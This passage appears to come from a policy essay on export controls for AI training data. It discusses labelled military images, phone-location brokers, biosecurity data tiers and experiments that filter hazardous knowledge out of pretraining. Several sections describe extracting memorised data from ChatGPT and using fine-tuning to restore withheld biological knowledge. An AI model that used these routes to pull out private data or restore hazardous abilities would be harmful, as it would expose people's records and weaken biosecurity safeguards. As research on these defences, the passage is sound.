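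The evidence that models leak their training data is stronger. In 2023 researchers at Google and several universities spent about $200 querying ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, some containing people's contact details. That supports the worry about personal data. It also means that a company can't count on keeping a data set secret if it sells access to a model trained on that data.

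A data set is also no harder to copy than a file of weights. Suppose a company records the position of a million phones once an hour for a year, and each record takes up 20 bytes. The collection would total about 175 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can copy in 23 minutes. Labels are smaller still. The label for a vehicle in a satellite image needs only the name of the image, the corners of a box and the type of vehicle, or about 50 bytes. Labels for 100,000 vehicles would fit in a five-megabyte email attachment. If a thief can buy the images elsewhere, limiting how fast data leaves the building won't protect the labels, which took the most work to produce.

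Data does have the advantage that an army can train a model on its records without connecting them to a public service, so only a few people, and no customers, need to see them.

Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University's CSET, accepted that data was valuable but doubted that export controls were the way to protect it. His July 2019 testimony appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). Buchanan divided AI into algorithms, data and computing power, and thought export controls suited only computing power, because computers are physical objects. Companies such as Google and Alibaba already had good reason to keep their data private, since it gave them a competitive advantage. He thought governments could better protect their sensitive data by classifying it, and private owners could better protect theirs with contracts restricting what buyers did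 with it.

This argument is convincing for a company's private data and a government's secrets, but much less so for data brokers, which collect personal records to sell them. A broker has no commercial reason to refuse a buyer, and a contract protects the people in the records only if the broker wants to enforce it. Buchanan himself told the Senate Banking Committee in written answers that the top technology companies had adequate reason to secure their systems, but that others did not take security nearly seriously enough.

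### Why the proposal leads back to models

A ban on exporting data would achieve little if a company could train a model on the data and export the model instead. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore conclude that restrictions on personal data would also have to cover models trained on it. They don't think a developer can solve the problem by removing the data's influence from a trained model, which is called "unlearning". They cite research in which an attacker with access to a model from before and after it unlearned a person's record could reconstruct the record by comparing the two versions. That attack worked on simple models, so it is weaker evidence about large ones.

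Controls on data would thus bring back controls on models, but would select models by their training data instead of by the amount of computing used to train them, which was the AI Diffusion Rule's test. Training data is arguably the better test, but it is harder for officials to apply. Weights don't come with a list of sources, so the government would have to rely on the developer's records, and a model usually learns from many collections mixed together.

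The test would also cover far too much. Almost every large language model has been trained on web pages that name real people. This includes Qwen and Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that the consequences are drastic. They want policymakers to consider removing personal data from the training of commercial models altogether and keeping military AI separate from those models. An American rule of this kind would not bind Chinese developers, and it would not have stopped ChatBIT, whose makers used their own military data.

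The same test is fairly easy to apply to a small model trained on one specialised collection. For example, a developer who has trained a network only on pictures of missile launchers can't plausibly claim not to know its purpose.

### What labels show about intent

According to SIPRI, data prepared for training is easier to classify than raw data, which rarely shows what anyone means to do with it. To get good results from most kinds of training, people have to select, label and arrange the data, and these choices increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. Arms producers often label data themselves or pay someone to make a private data set for them. An official can then use the labels and the contract to decide whether the data was "required" for a controlled weapon or the resulting software was "specially designed" for one.

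SIPRI does not work through particular data sets, but its tests give fairly clear answers for four common kinds.

The first is a **web scrape**, a huge collection of text copied from public websites to train a language model. Most of the text is public, and so generally exempt. A developer may have spent a great deal on cleaning and selecting the text, and can keep that selection secret, but a collection with so many uses is too general to be "required".

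Raw satellite images show tanks as well as wheat fields. Farmers, insurers and map makers buy them, so the images alone do not count as "required" for a weapon. An exporter might still need a licence under the catch-all controls if the buyer was building a nuclear weapon, or if the images had a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. American satellite operators need a separate licence to run their satellites, and the government can use it to limit what they photograph.

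Suppose that an arms company labels the military vehicles in the same images to train a missile to recognise them. The labels are like techniques D and E in BIS's example of the 400-megahertz product. The missile's developer needs the raw images too, but the labels are what enable the missile to find a tank. If the missile is on a control list, there is a strong case that the labelled set is required technology.

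Bulk phone-location records are the hardest case. Advertisers buy them to find out which shops people visit, and nobody has labelled them for use in a weapon. Under SIPRI's tests, they could normally be exported without a licence unless a catch-all control applied. Yet they can show where soldiers work, sleep and take their children to school. In 2024, journalists from WIRED and two German news organisations examined more than three billion phone locations that an American broker had provided as a free sample, and could follow devices from American bases in Germany to private homes.

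| Data set | Link to a weapon | Likely position under export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Web scrape | None in particular | Free to export; largely public |
| Raw satellite images | Depends on the buyer | Catch-all controls only |
| Images labelled for a missile | Shown by the labels and the contract | Controlled if the missile is, unless published |
| Phone-location records | None, though useful for targeting | Mostly outside the controls |

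So export law is best at covering the labelled images and worst at covering the personal records that most concern Khlaaf and colleagues. They propose restricting data for military purposes ranging from intelligence to "communications and computers". Unless the restrictions also took labels into account, much as SIPRI does, a category that broad could cover much of the technology industry's data.

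Labelled images, too, are only worth controlling if they haven't been published. In the 1990s the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA made radar images of Soviet-built tanks and other vehicles, labelled by type, to develop automatic target recognition. They released part of the collection, known as MSTAR, to the public, and researchers in China and elsewhere have used it ever since. Nobody could usefully control those images now, but a newer, unpublished collection with better images could still be worth controlling.

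### What export law already covers

Flynn concluded that militarily sensitive data sets were the only ones worth controlling, and that the US Munitions List already covered them. The list includes "technical data", which means information required to design, build, operate or repair a weapon or other listed item. As an example, Flynn cited the arms company Raytheon, which had noted that the list's category for military electronics already affected AI in this way. He thought new controls on data without a military use would probably fail and would damage American companies.

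The first part of Flynn's answer still seems right. A contractor that labels photographs of tanks for a missile probably knows that its data is sensitive without a new law. The existing law could be clearer, because "technical data" suggests blueprints and manuals, and officials have published little about when labelled photographs count. SIPRI recommends that states explain how they interpret these terms. But Flynn was writing about weapons and surveillance software, and his answer doesn't help with phone records that a broker sells for advertising.

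The United States has also tried to control a tool for making labelled data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) required a licence from that January to send certain software for analysing satellite images anywhere except Canada. The software had to do four things:

- let a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples with and without the object;
- adjust the examples with the object to a common scale, colour and rotation;
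- train a neural network on the examples;
- use the network to find the object in other images by matching its rotation pattern.

The rule covered only the program people used to create the labels and train on them, not the images or the finished labels.

Dave Aitel, who founded the security company Immunity, pointed out in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* that the first three items describe almost any image recognition project. He also objected that the rule contained no numbers. A chip maker can check whether its product exceeds a stated limit, but a programmer can't measure whether software is too good at finding houses. The same code could process medical scans or computer games without coming under the rule, and similar programs were already public.

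These objections apply less to labelled data than to software. A program that finds tanks can be retrained to find tumours, but 100,000 labelled images of tanks are of little use to a hospital. At the same hearing as Buchanan, Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, advised regulators to wait until a technology's military applications took shape and then control those. Controls on labelled data would fit this advice because a set of labels is highly specific to its application.

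The control on the software appears to have lapsed. BIS had put the software in 0Y521, the temporary category that Mayer Brown has since suggested for AI models. An item stays there for a year, and BIS can extend that period twice if the United States has asked its partners to adopt the same control. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the government proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement in time. But the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and did not have enough time to discuss the proposal in 2021. BIS extended the control both years.

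The second extension ran until 6 January 2023. Under *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the software moves on that date to EAR99, a category that needs no licence for most exports, unless BIS renews its classification or changes it. BIS would have had to publish any further extension. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, has the same date and no amendment after January 2022.

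### The Justice Department's rule on personal data

The main American control on personal data is a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025, though it is not an export control in the usual sense. It implements an executive order that President Biden signed in February 2024 to keep sensitive data about Americans from certain foreign governments. The rule applies to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people with specified links to them.

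The rule sets a threshold for each type of data, counted over twelve months. For example, it covers the precise locations of more than 1,000 American devices, the health records of more than 10,000 people, or the genetic data of more than 100 people. Location data from certain government sites is covered in any amount. Removing names or encrypting the records does not exempt them, because a buyer may still be able to identify the people.

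An American broker therefore can't sell a year of location records from 5,000 phones to a company in Beijing. It can sell them to a company in France, but only under a contract that forbids reselling them to any of the six countries. An American firm may still hire a Chinese supplier or employee who would see such data, if it follows the government's security requirements.

This approach avoids the problem that phone records pose under SIPRI's tests, since the government doesn't have to connect the data to a weapon. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that the 2024 order restricted data but not the models trained on it. The final rule partly addresses this objection with the example of a chatbot that was trained on bulk health records and can reproduce them in response to certain prompts. A company that knows or should know this can't license the chatbot to a covered buyer. If the model has learned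 general patterns from the records but can't reproduce them, the company can probably license it.

Foreign intelligence services can get around the rule by stealing data. Hackers took background-check files on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach discovered in 2015, and American officials blamed China. No later law can get those files back. Some of the information is now out of date, as phone location data is once people move or change jobs, but the stolen fingerprints still match their owners.

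### Free speech and data

Restrictions on data also raise a First Amendment question, on which the leading case is the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. Companies such as IMS Health bought pharmacies' records of what each doctor prescribed, analysed them and supplied the results to drug makers. The drug makers' sales staff used the results to decide what to say to each doctor. Vermont prohibited pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed.

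The Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" for First Amendment purposes. Vermont had let researchers and others use the same records and had singled out drug marketing because it disliked the message. Kennedy suggested that a broader privacy law, allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified cases, would have been easier to defend. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the law was ordinary business regulation.

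If Rozenshtein is right that model weights are more like a tool than like speech, data may have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than a model trained on it. But the Justice Department's rule has a good chance of surviving a challenge. It restricts who may receive data because of what a foreign government might do with it, and it doesn't single out anyone's message. It also exempts personal data that is already lawfully public through government records or widely distributed media. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the justices accepted that stopping China from collecting data on tens of millions of Americans was an important interest.

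A law against training models on such public material would be harder to defend. The same is true of a law that prevented an American developer from training a model for American customers on lawfully purchased records, because it would restrict how a speaker may use information, as Vermont's law did. The proposal to remove personal data from commercial training sets would therefore be easier to defend as part of a general privacy law than as a special rule for AI companies.

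### China's limits on data leaving the country

China controls outgoing data more broadly. Its Data Security Law of 2021 created a category of "important data", meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or public health if leaked or tampered with. A company must pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad. Under rules from March 2024, a company generally also needs an assessment to export personal information about more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. The Data Security Law separately allows export controls on data connected with controlled products.

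These limits have affected Tesla, an American car maker that trains its driver-assistance system on video from its customers' cars. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that China would not let Tesla take its training video out of the country, and the United States would not let it train the system there. Tesla instead used a simulator and videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet. It released the system in China the next month, and some early users reported that it drove in bicycle lanes.

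China's restriction made Tesla's work harder and perhaps its product worse, though a system new to a country's roads would make some mistakes anyway. The restriction didn't keep Tesla out, because there was enough public video to use instead. A developer who needed pictures of Chinese missile launchers would have fewer public sources.

### Ukraine's battlefield footage

Ukraine has some of the most valuable military training data in the world, and it shares that data under conditions it sets. Its drones have filmed the war with Russia since 2022. The founder of OCHI, a system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, told Reuters in 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage. Developers can use the footage to teach a model what a tank looks like under a net, in smoke or half hidden by trees, which ordinary photo collections would seldom show.

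In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let allies train their AI models on its combat data. He has called the data one of Ukraine's cards in dealing with other countries. Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, has also opened a "data room" with the American software company Palantir, where approved developers train models to detect and intercept drones.

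Under this arrangement, the government can decide who gets access and what they may train, and it can shut out a partner that breaks the terms. This is close to what Buchanan recommended, since it relies on secrecy and contracts instead of a control list. But a partner that takes a trained model home also takes much of what the model learned from the footage, and Ukraine cannot recall it, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA.

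Ukraine keeps its advantage by continuing to collect footage. Armies change their camouflage and bring in new vehicles, so a model trained on footage from 2023 will miss things in 2026. A partner that wants current footage has to stay on good terms with Kyiv. This advantage is greatest over countries that are not fighting. But Russia has filmed the same battles from the other side, and Ukraine cannot control those recordings.

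### RAND on data for drones

A RAND report of February 2026 on export controls for AI and drones considers whether the United States should control military training data. Pascal published a ChatGPT summary of the report in *RAND's message is bracing*. According to the summary, a drone that steers itself often needs only a cheap chip, well below the level at which American controls begin. Military training data might be easier to restrict than such chips, because recordings of drones dodging fire or flying without satellite navigation have few civilian uses and are seldom sold.

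A government would first have to define military training data and find a way to recognise it. It would also need to distinguish models trained on that data from other models, which BIS doesn't yet have the expertise to do. According to the summary, an enemy can sometimes collect similar data for itself.

Accounts of the report differ on how firmly RAND supports controlling training data. ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026) presents a shift from hardware to military training data as a recommendation. Pascal's summary describes the shift as speculative and leaves it out of the list of main recommendations, which mostly concern expertise, staffing and cooperation between departments. Pascal's more cautious account fits better with the definitional problems RAND apparently found.

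Meanwhile, the United States has loosened its export controls on small drones. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* explains that a rule from August 2026 removed national-security controls on software and technology for certain drones that can fly for less than three hours. Previously the limit was 30 minutes. Controls on technology depend on the product it is for, so training data for these drones now generally needs a licence only if the buyer or purpose is military. Data for a drone designed as a weapon can still come under the munitions list.

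## What withholding training data achieves

Controlling training data is worthwhile only if a model trained without the data lacks the ability the data would have given it. Researchers have tested this by training two versions of a model, one on all the data and one with a subject left out, and comparing them. Most of these researchers removed material from their own training sets to make open-weight models harder to misuse, but their results also suggest what a government could gain by keeping data from a rival.

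### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment. Researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed biology text that might be relevant to biological weapons. They then tested the models on "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts from the same field that are harmless in themselves.

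The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which another language model had extracted from thousands of scientific papers. In the strict version, the team discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. In a gentler version, the team used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restored many of them. Even when applied to both phases, the classifier added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

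On a multiple-choice test of the withheld subject, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the strictly filtered one 35 per cent, where guessing would give 25. On a harder version, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, filtering reduced the score from 36 per cent to 24, no better than chance. Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge. The average over four ordinary tests was 56.1 per cent without filtering, 55.5 with the strict filter, and 57.9 when the team used the gentler filter in the final phase. But the unfiltered model was already weak, so the filter had little knowledge to remove.

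The team then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 papers on the withheld subject. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens.

That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only 0.055 per cent of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get, because the test and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble. If they are right, filtering a model's training data works best when the material is also hard to find elsewhere, which is an argument for controlling data at its source.

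The filtered models could still understand and use the withheld facts when somebody supplied them. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Supplying knowledge this way is harder with large collections of images or measurements, where the useful information is a pattern spread over many thousands of examples.

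O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for every kind of behaviour. Other researchers who removed abusive text from training data found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. Filtering may work better for precise scientific facts, which may appear in only a few documents, than for rudeness, which takes no special knowledge.

### How long the ignorance lasts

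Medicine is a safer subject for such experiments because it does no harm if a model regains the knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, while trying to keep text about biology. One filter removed whole documents, and another removed only the medical words and phrases within them. With the finer filter, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With the document filter, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing. Filtering whole documents leaves in medical passages from documents on other subjects, and models learn from those too.

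Both filters set larger models back further, which is encouraging for their use on the best models. But the setback lasts only until a model is trained on the missing data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with about a billion weights without medical documents, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

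Adding a form of reverse training made the effect of withholding data about twenty times harder to undo. After every fifty ordinary steps, one step adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Even then, 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training, were enough to undo the effect.

The two experiments measured different things, so these figures, though they look much worse, can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their style and vocabulary. A text the length of a novel can't contain much medical knowledge, so the model had probably not recovered most of the facts.

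Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, examined how much a model learns about a withheld subject from everything else it reads. One test used chess, where a player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must deal with the attack at once, so most ordinary moves become illegal. They trained models on games in which no check ever occurred, then gave them positions with a check and had them rank the legal replies. These models ranked the human player's move first in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on all kinds of games. The models trained without checks had learned from other positions what a good move looks like.

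They had more trouble with the rule that a player must get out of check. In a related test, a model that had never trained on replies to check gave about half of its probability to moves that left the king in check. Once its training data included those replies, it began to correct this within a million tokens, less than 1 per cent of what a new model would have needed to learn the skill.

Marosi and Antal also worked out what happens when a filter lets some material through. Suppose that a model trains on a share *f* of the examples of a skill. For replies to check, the odds that it prefers a legal escape to a move that leaves the king in danger are

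odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) is for a model trained on all the examples and odds(0) is for one trained on none, and all three models are equally good at the rest of chess. If the fully trained model's odds are 9 to 1 and the untrained model's are 1 to 1, they choose correctly 90 and 50 per cent of the time. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the examples leaves *f* at 0.1. The odds are then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 to 1, and the model chooses correctly 64 per cent of the time. So blocking 90 per cent of the examples removes just under two thirds of the gain in accuracy. The formula also worked for country capitals in a model with 7 billion weights, but other skills needed an adjusted version.

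Their largest test of a whole subject used Rust, a programming language. They trained a 7-billion-weight model with only 3 per cent of the usual Rust documents. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for an unfiltered model. After they restored the documents, the model closed half of that gap using 2.1 per cent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. At first, only 18 per cent of the Rust programs it wrote would compile, or translate into a form that a computer can run, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13 per cent of the original, 37 per cent compiled, compared with 41 per cent for the unfiltered model.

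In most of the tests, the better the model had become at everything else, the less data it needed for relearning. This weakens data controls, because a rival that lacks a data set today can keep improving its general models. When it later steals or buys a small sample, those models will learn more from the sample than last year's would have.

General progress helps much less with learning facts when other data contains no clues to them. When Marosi and Antal assigned the wrong capital to each country, a well-trained model needed 12 times as much data to learn the false list as the true one, whereas the two lists were about equally hard for a new model. The well-trained model had evidently learned a lot about the real capitals from other text. It could not have learned about an aircraft's radar reflection this way if nobody had described the aircraft.

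### Biological models trained without viruses

Developers of biological models already withhold training data for safety. These models learn from protein or gene sequences much as language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes two cases. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins, and the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Both models did worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses.

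A more controlled test came in October with *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). It compared protein models trained with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Larger models are normally better at predicting the effects of mutations. On non-viral proteins, the models trained without viral data improved with size 99 per cent as much as the others. On viral proteins they improved only about 36 per cent as much, though the margin of error was wide. Further training on the withheld sequences restored most of the lost performance with a modest amount of computing, although larger models needed more.

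When Maiwald and colleagues withheld training data on only some virus families, the models' predictions got worse mostly for those families. Unlike the chess models, these models could not easily use neighbouring families to fill in what was missing. This supports narrow controls, since a government could restrict data on a few dangerous families and leave the rest of virology alone. However, a single family accounted for most of the measured loss, and the effect on several others was too small or uncertain to be strong evidence. The tests also did not measure whether withholding the data would reduce anyone's ability to do harm.

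### Biosecurity data levels

The most developed plan for controlling such data comes from a group that includes Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University. They describe it in the workshop paper on pathogen data and in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed a general call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, though not these particular levels.

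The plan sorts data by what a model could learn from it:

| Level | Data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General sequences and structures of viruses that infect complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity is logged |
| 2 | How animal viruses spread between species or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
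| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Bloomfield and colleagues would not let raw weights leave if the model had been trained on highly hazardous data. They cite health research systems such as OpenSAFELY in England, which already let scientists analyse patient records this way. Training a large model inside such a system would need far more computing power, and they want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

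An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. The restrictions would cover only new data, and the government would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

Deciding what belongs at each level is difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because people answer so differently, but their own levels use the same phrase. They want the board to replace it with lists of virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data, but nobody has yet done the experiments needed to justify such lists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which calls filtering one of the most durable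 defences, also concedes that researchers have not established which training content leads to which abilities.

The levels are also based on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, most of which are public. If that approach keeps improving, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data.

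Exceptions for outbreaks are sensible but hard to time. Scientists most need to share data in the first days, before anyone knows how serious an outbreak is, so an exception that needs a committee meeting would come too late. The data may also be most sensitive in those first days.

In the United States, a rule that stopped a privately funded biologist from publishing her own measurements could also be a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. If Congress does not act, Bloomfield and colleagues want agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to start by applying restrictions to the researchers they fund. But under NSDD-189, the Reagan directive on fundamental research, agencies may not restrict unclassified results unless a statute authorizes it. The NIH would probably have to rely on rules about who may use a shared database, like those it already has for human genetic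 data.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the EAR already control unpublished information on producing certain pathogens and toxins. These controls can also obstruct safety work, because an AI company may need a licence before a foreign expert can see the results of its biological tests. Getting a licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing in weeks. Experts from many allied countries need no licence under the EAR, but the rules for military information are stricter. Any new control on data would need a clear exception for safety tests.

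### Ways round a data control

The simplest way around withheld training data is to use a copy that is already public. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says that developers currently have to guess which viral data to exclude. Even if they guess right, other people can download the model and train it on whatever remains on the web. This workaround applies to most virus sequences, web text and old military collections such as the MSTAR radar images, but not to the many measurements that nobody has made yet. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies report, notes that good biological data sets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

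A rival can also collect the data itself if it can observe the same things. Any country with access to satellite pictures can label the parked tanks in them, and Russia has its own footage of the war in Ukraine. The *Deep Ignorance* test materials cost $200,000, which might stop an individual but not a government. Other data can't be collected without the object itself. To learn how a stealth aircraft looks on radar from every angle, an air force needs the aircraft, an instrumented range and many flights, and only the aircraft's owner is likely to have all three.

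Simulation works best where people know the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A secret archive of human games would have given its owner no lasting advantage. Physical systems are harder because simulators are never exact. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich reported that a drone trained mostly in simulation had beaten human champions in races. The team had used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors, and a small amount of this data was enough. Recordings of drones under fire would be harder to replace, since the simulator would also have to predict what the enemy does.

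Some evidence, though not recent, suggests that simulated images can replace real military ones in training. The US Air Force's SAMPLE collection pairs real radar images of ten military vehicles, taken from MSTAR, with simulated images of the same vehicles. In 2021 Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on the simulated images and tested them on the real ones. At first the networks did badly, because simulated images differ from real ones in ways that hardly matter to a person. After changes to the training, they got more than 95 per cent right. This is a serious weakness in any plan to protect labelled radar images. But whoever made the simulations had detailed computer models of the vehicles, matched to the particular ones in the real images. An enemy who had never been near a new vehicle would have to guess its shape and materials. Tanks in battle are also often partly hidden.

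Biology is much harder to simulate. Bloomfield and colleagues base their stricter levels on the view that cells and organisms are too complicated for anyone to reliably predict a virus's behavior from its genome. Text is easier to generate because a developer can have a stronger model write the examples, as in distillation, but only on subjects the stronger model already knows.

Finally, a model may infer the missing knowledge from related data. Models trained on chess data without checks still learned good moves, whereas the protein models learned little about one virus family from data on another. A government would need to test whether such inference is possible for each kind of data before relying on a control. It could do this fairly cheaply by training small models with and without the data.

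### How much training data a model gives away

A developer can also publish training data by accident when it releases a model. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each example better, and if an example appears often enough, the model may learn it word for word. Researchers test for this, which they call memorisation, by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly.

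In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data, the Pile. The Pile contains more than 800 gigabytes of text, so 1 per cent is about eight gigabytes. Larger models memorised more, and all models were more likely to memorise passages that appeared many times in the data. Longer prompts also elicited more of the memorised text.

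A model can memorise some documents far more fully than the average. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, meaning that it would reproduce 50-token passages from that share of the book at least half the time. It had memorised far less of most other books they tested. Unlike most secret documents, popular books appear all over the internet, in whole or in quotations.

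Image generators memorise less, judging by a 2023 test of Stable Diffusion. Carlini and colleagues looked for copies of the 350,000 most repeated images in its training data and recovered about a hundred, or 0.03 per cent.

These rates suggest that a record which appears once in a huge collection is fairly safe. A small, specialised data set is at greater risk, because developers often fine-tune a model on the same examples several times. The model has plenty of room to store them. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight, or roughly three gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. A set of labels for 100,000 vehicles takes up only five megabytes.

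A model can reveal what its training data was for even if it hasn't memorised the data. Someone who obtained the weights of a network that recognises tanks could run it on a large collection of satellite images and get a new labelled set, with some mistakes, without seeing the original. Protecting an image recogniser's training labels is therefore mostly pointless if its weights are released.

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates, or by using training methods that limit how much any single record can affect the weights. These methods can protect one patient in a medical database, though they usually make the model less accurate. They do not hide the general patterns shared across records, which may be what a military rival wants. Selling access instead of releasing weights also helps, but the attack on ChatGPT showed that customers can still extract some of the data.

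### Which data sets are worth defending

A data set is easiest to defend if nobody has published it, if collecting it again would be expensive, and if few people hold copies. It also helps if nobody can simulate it well, and if it soon goes out of date, as Ukraine's footage does. Few data sets have all of these properties:

| Data set | Unpublished? | Costly to collect? | Soon out of date? | Few holders? | Hard to simulate? |
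|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Known virus sequences | Mostly not | No longer | No | No | Partly |
| New measurements of dangerous viruses | Yes, if controlled early | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phone locations | On sale | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Labelled images of a known vehicle | Sometimes | Moderately | When armies modify it | Sometimes | No, given a good computer model |
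| Radar measurements of a secret aircraft | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Yes | Yes, without its design |
| Current combat footage | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No, both armies have it | Partly |

Phone locations have two of the five properties but are a poor candidate for export controls, because anyone can buy them. The owner of a secret aircraft already has strong reason to classify its radar measurements, so an export control on them would add little.

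The case for a new control is probably strongest for new measurements of dangerous viruses, which are expensive to make and hard to simulate. A leaked measurement will be as useful to a model in ten years as it is now, and probably more useful if better models continue to need less data. Scientists usually publish such measurements, often as soon as they have written a paper, so officials would have to decide which ones to protect before then. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want researchers to classify their data before collecting it.

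## How much time secrecy buys, compared with controls on chips

Restricting data on dangerous viruses would only delay a determined government, which could make the measurements itself. A secret training method or a shortage of chips also causes a delay, and a simple formula expresses both delays in months so people can compare them.

### A formula for delay

Effective compute is the number of chips a developer has, multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A developer with 100,000 chips and a method that gets twice as much out of each one has the effective compute of 200,000 chips. Suppose that everyone's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year and that a rival has only 1/*m* as much as the leader. The rival reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when

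*g*ᵗ = *m*, so *t* = ln(*m*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If *g* is 10, a secret method that triples the effective compute of every chip leaves a rival without it about 5.7 months behind (ln(3) ÷ ln(10) = 0.48 years). A rival that has the method but only a fifth of the leader's chips is about 8.4 months behind. A rival with a fifth of the chips and without the method has a fifteenth of the leader's effective compute and is 14.1 months behind, the sum of the two delays.

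These inputs are illustrative, though a *g* of 10 was reasonable a few years ago. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year. The 22,000-fold improvement in methods between 2012 and 2023 equals about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a *g* of 10 to 12.5.

Growth may be faster now. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If effective compute is also growing twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, *g* is 100 and the delays halve, to 2.9 months for the secret and 4.2 months for the chip shortage. The leader would then be ahead for fewer months but get more done in each.

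According to more recent figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That makes *m* about 7.2. With *g* still at 10, the delay is about 10.3 months.

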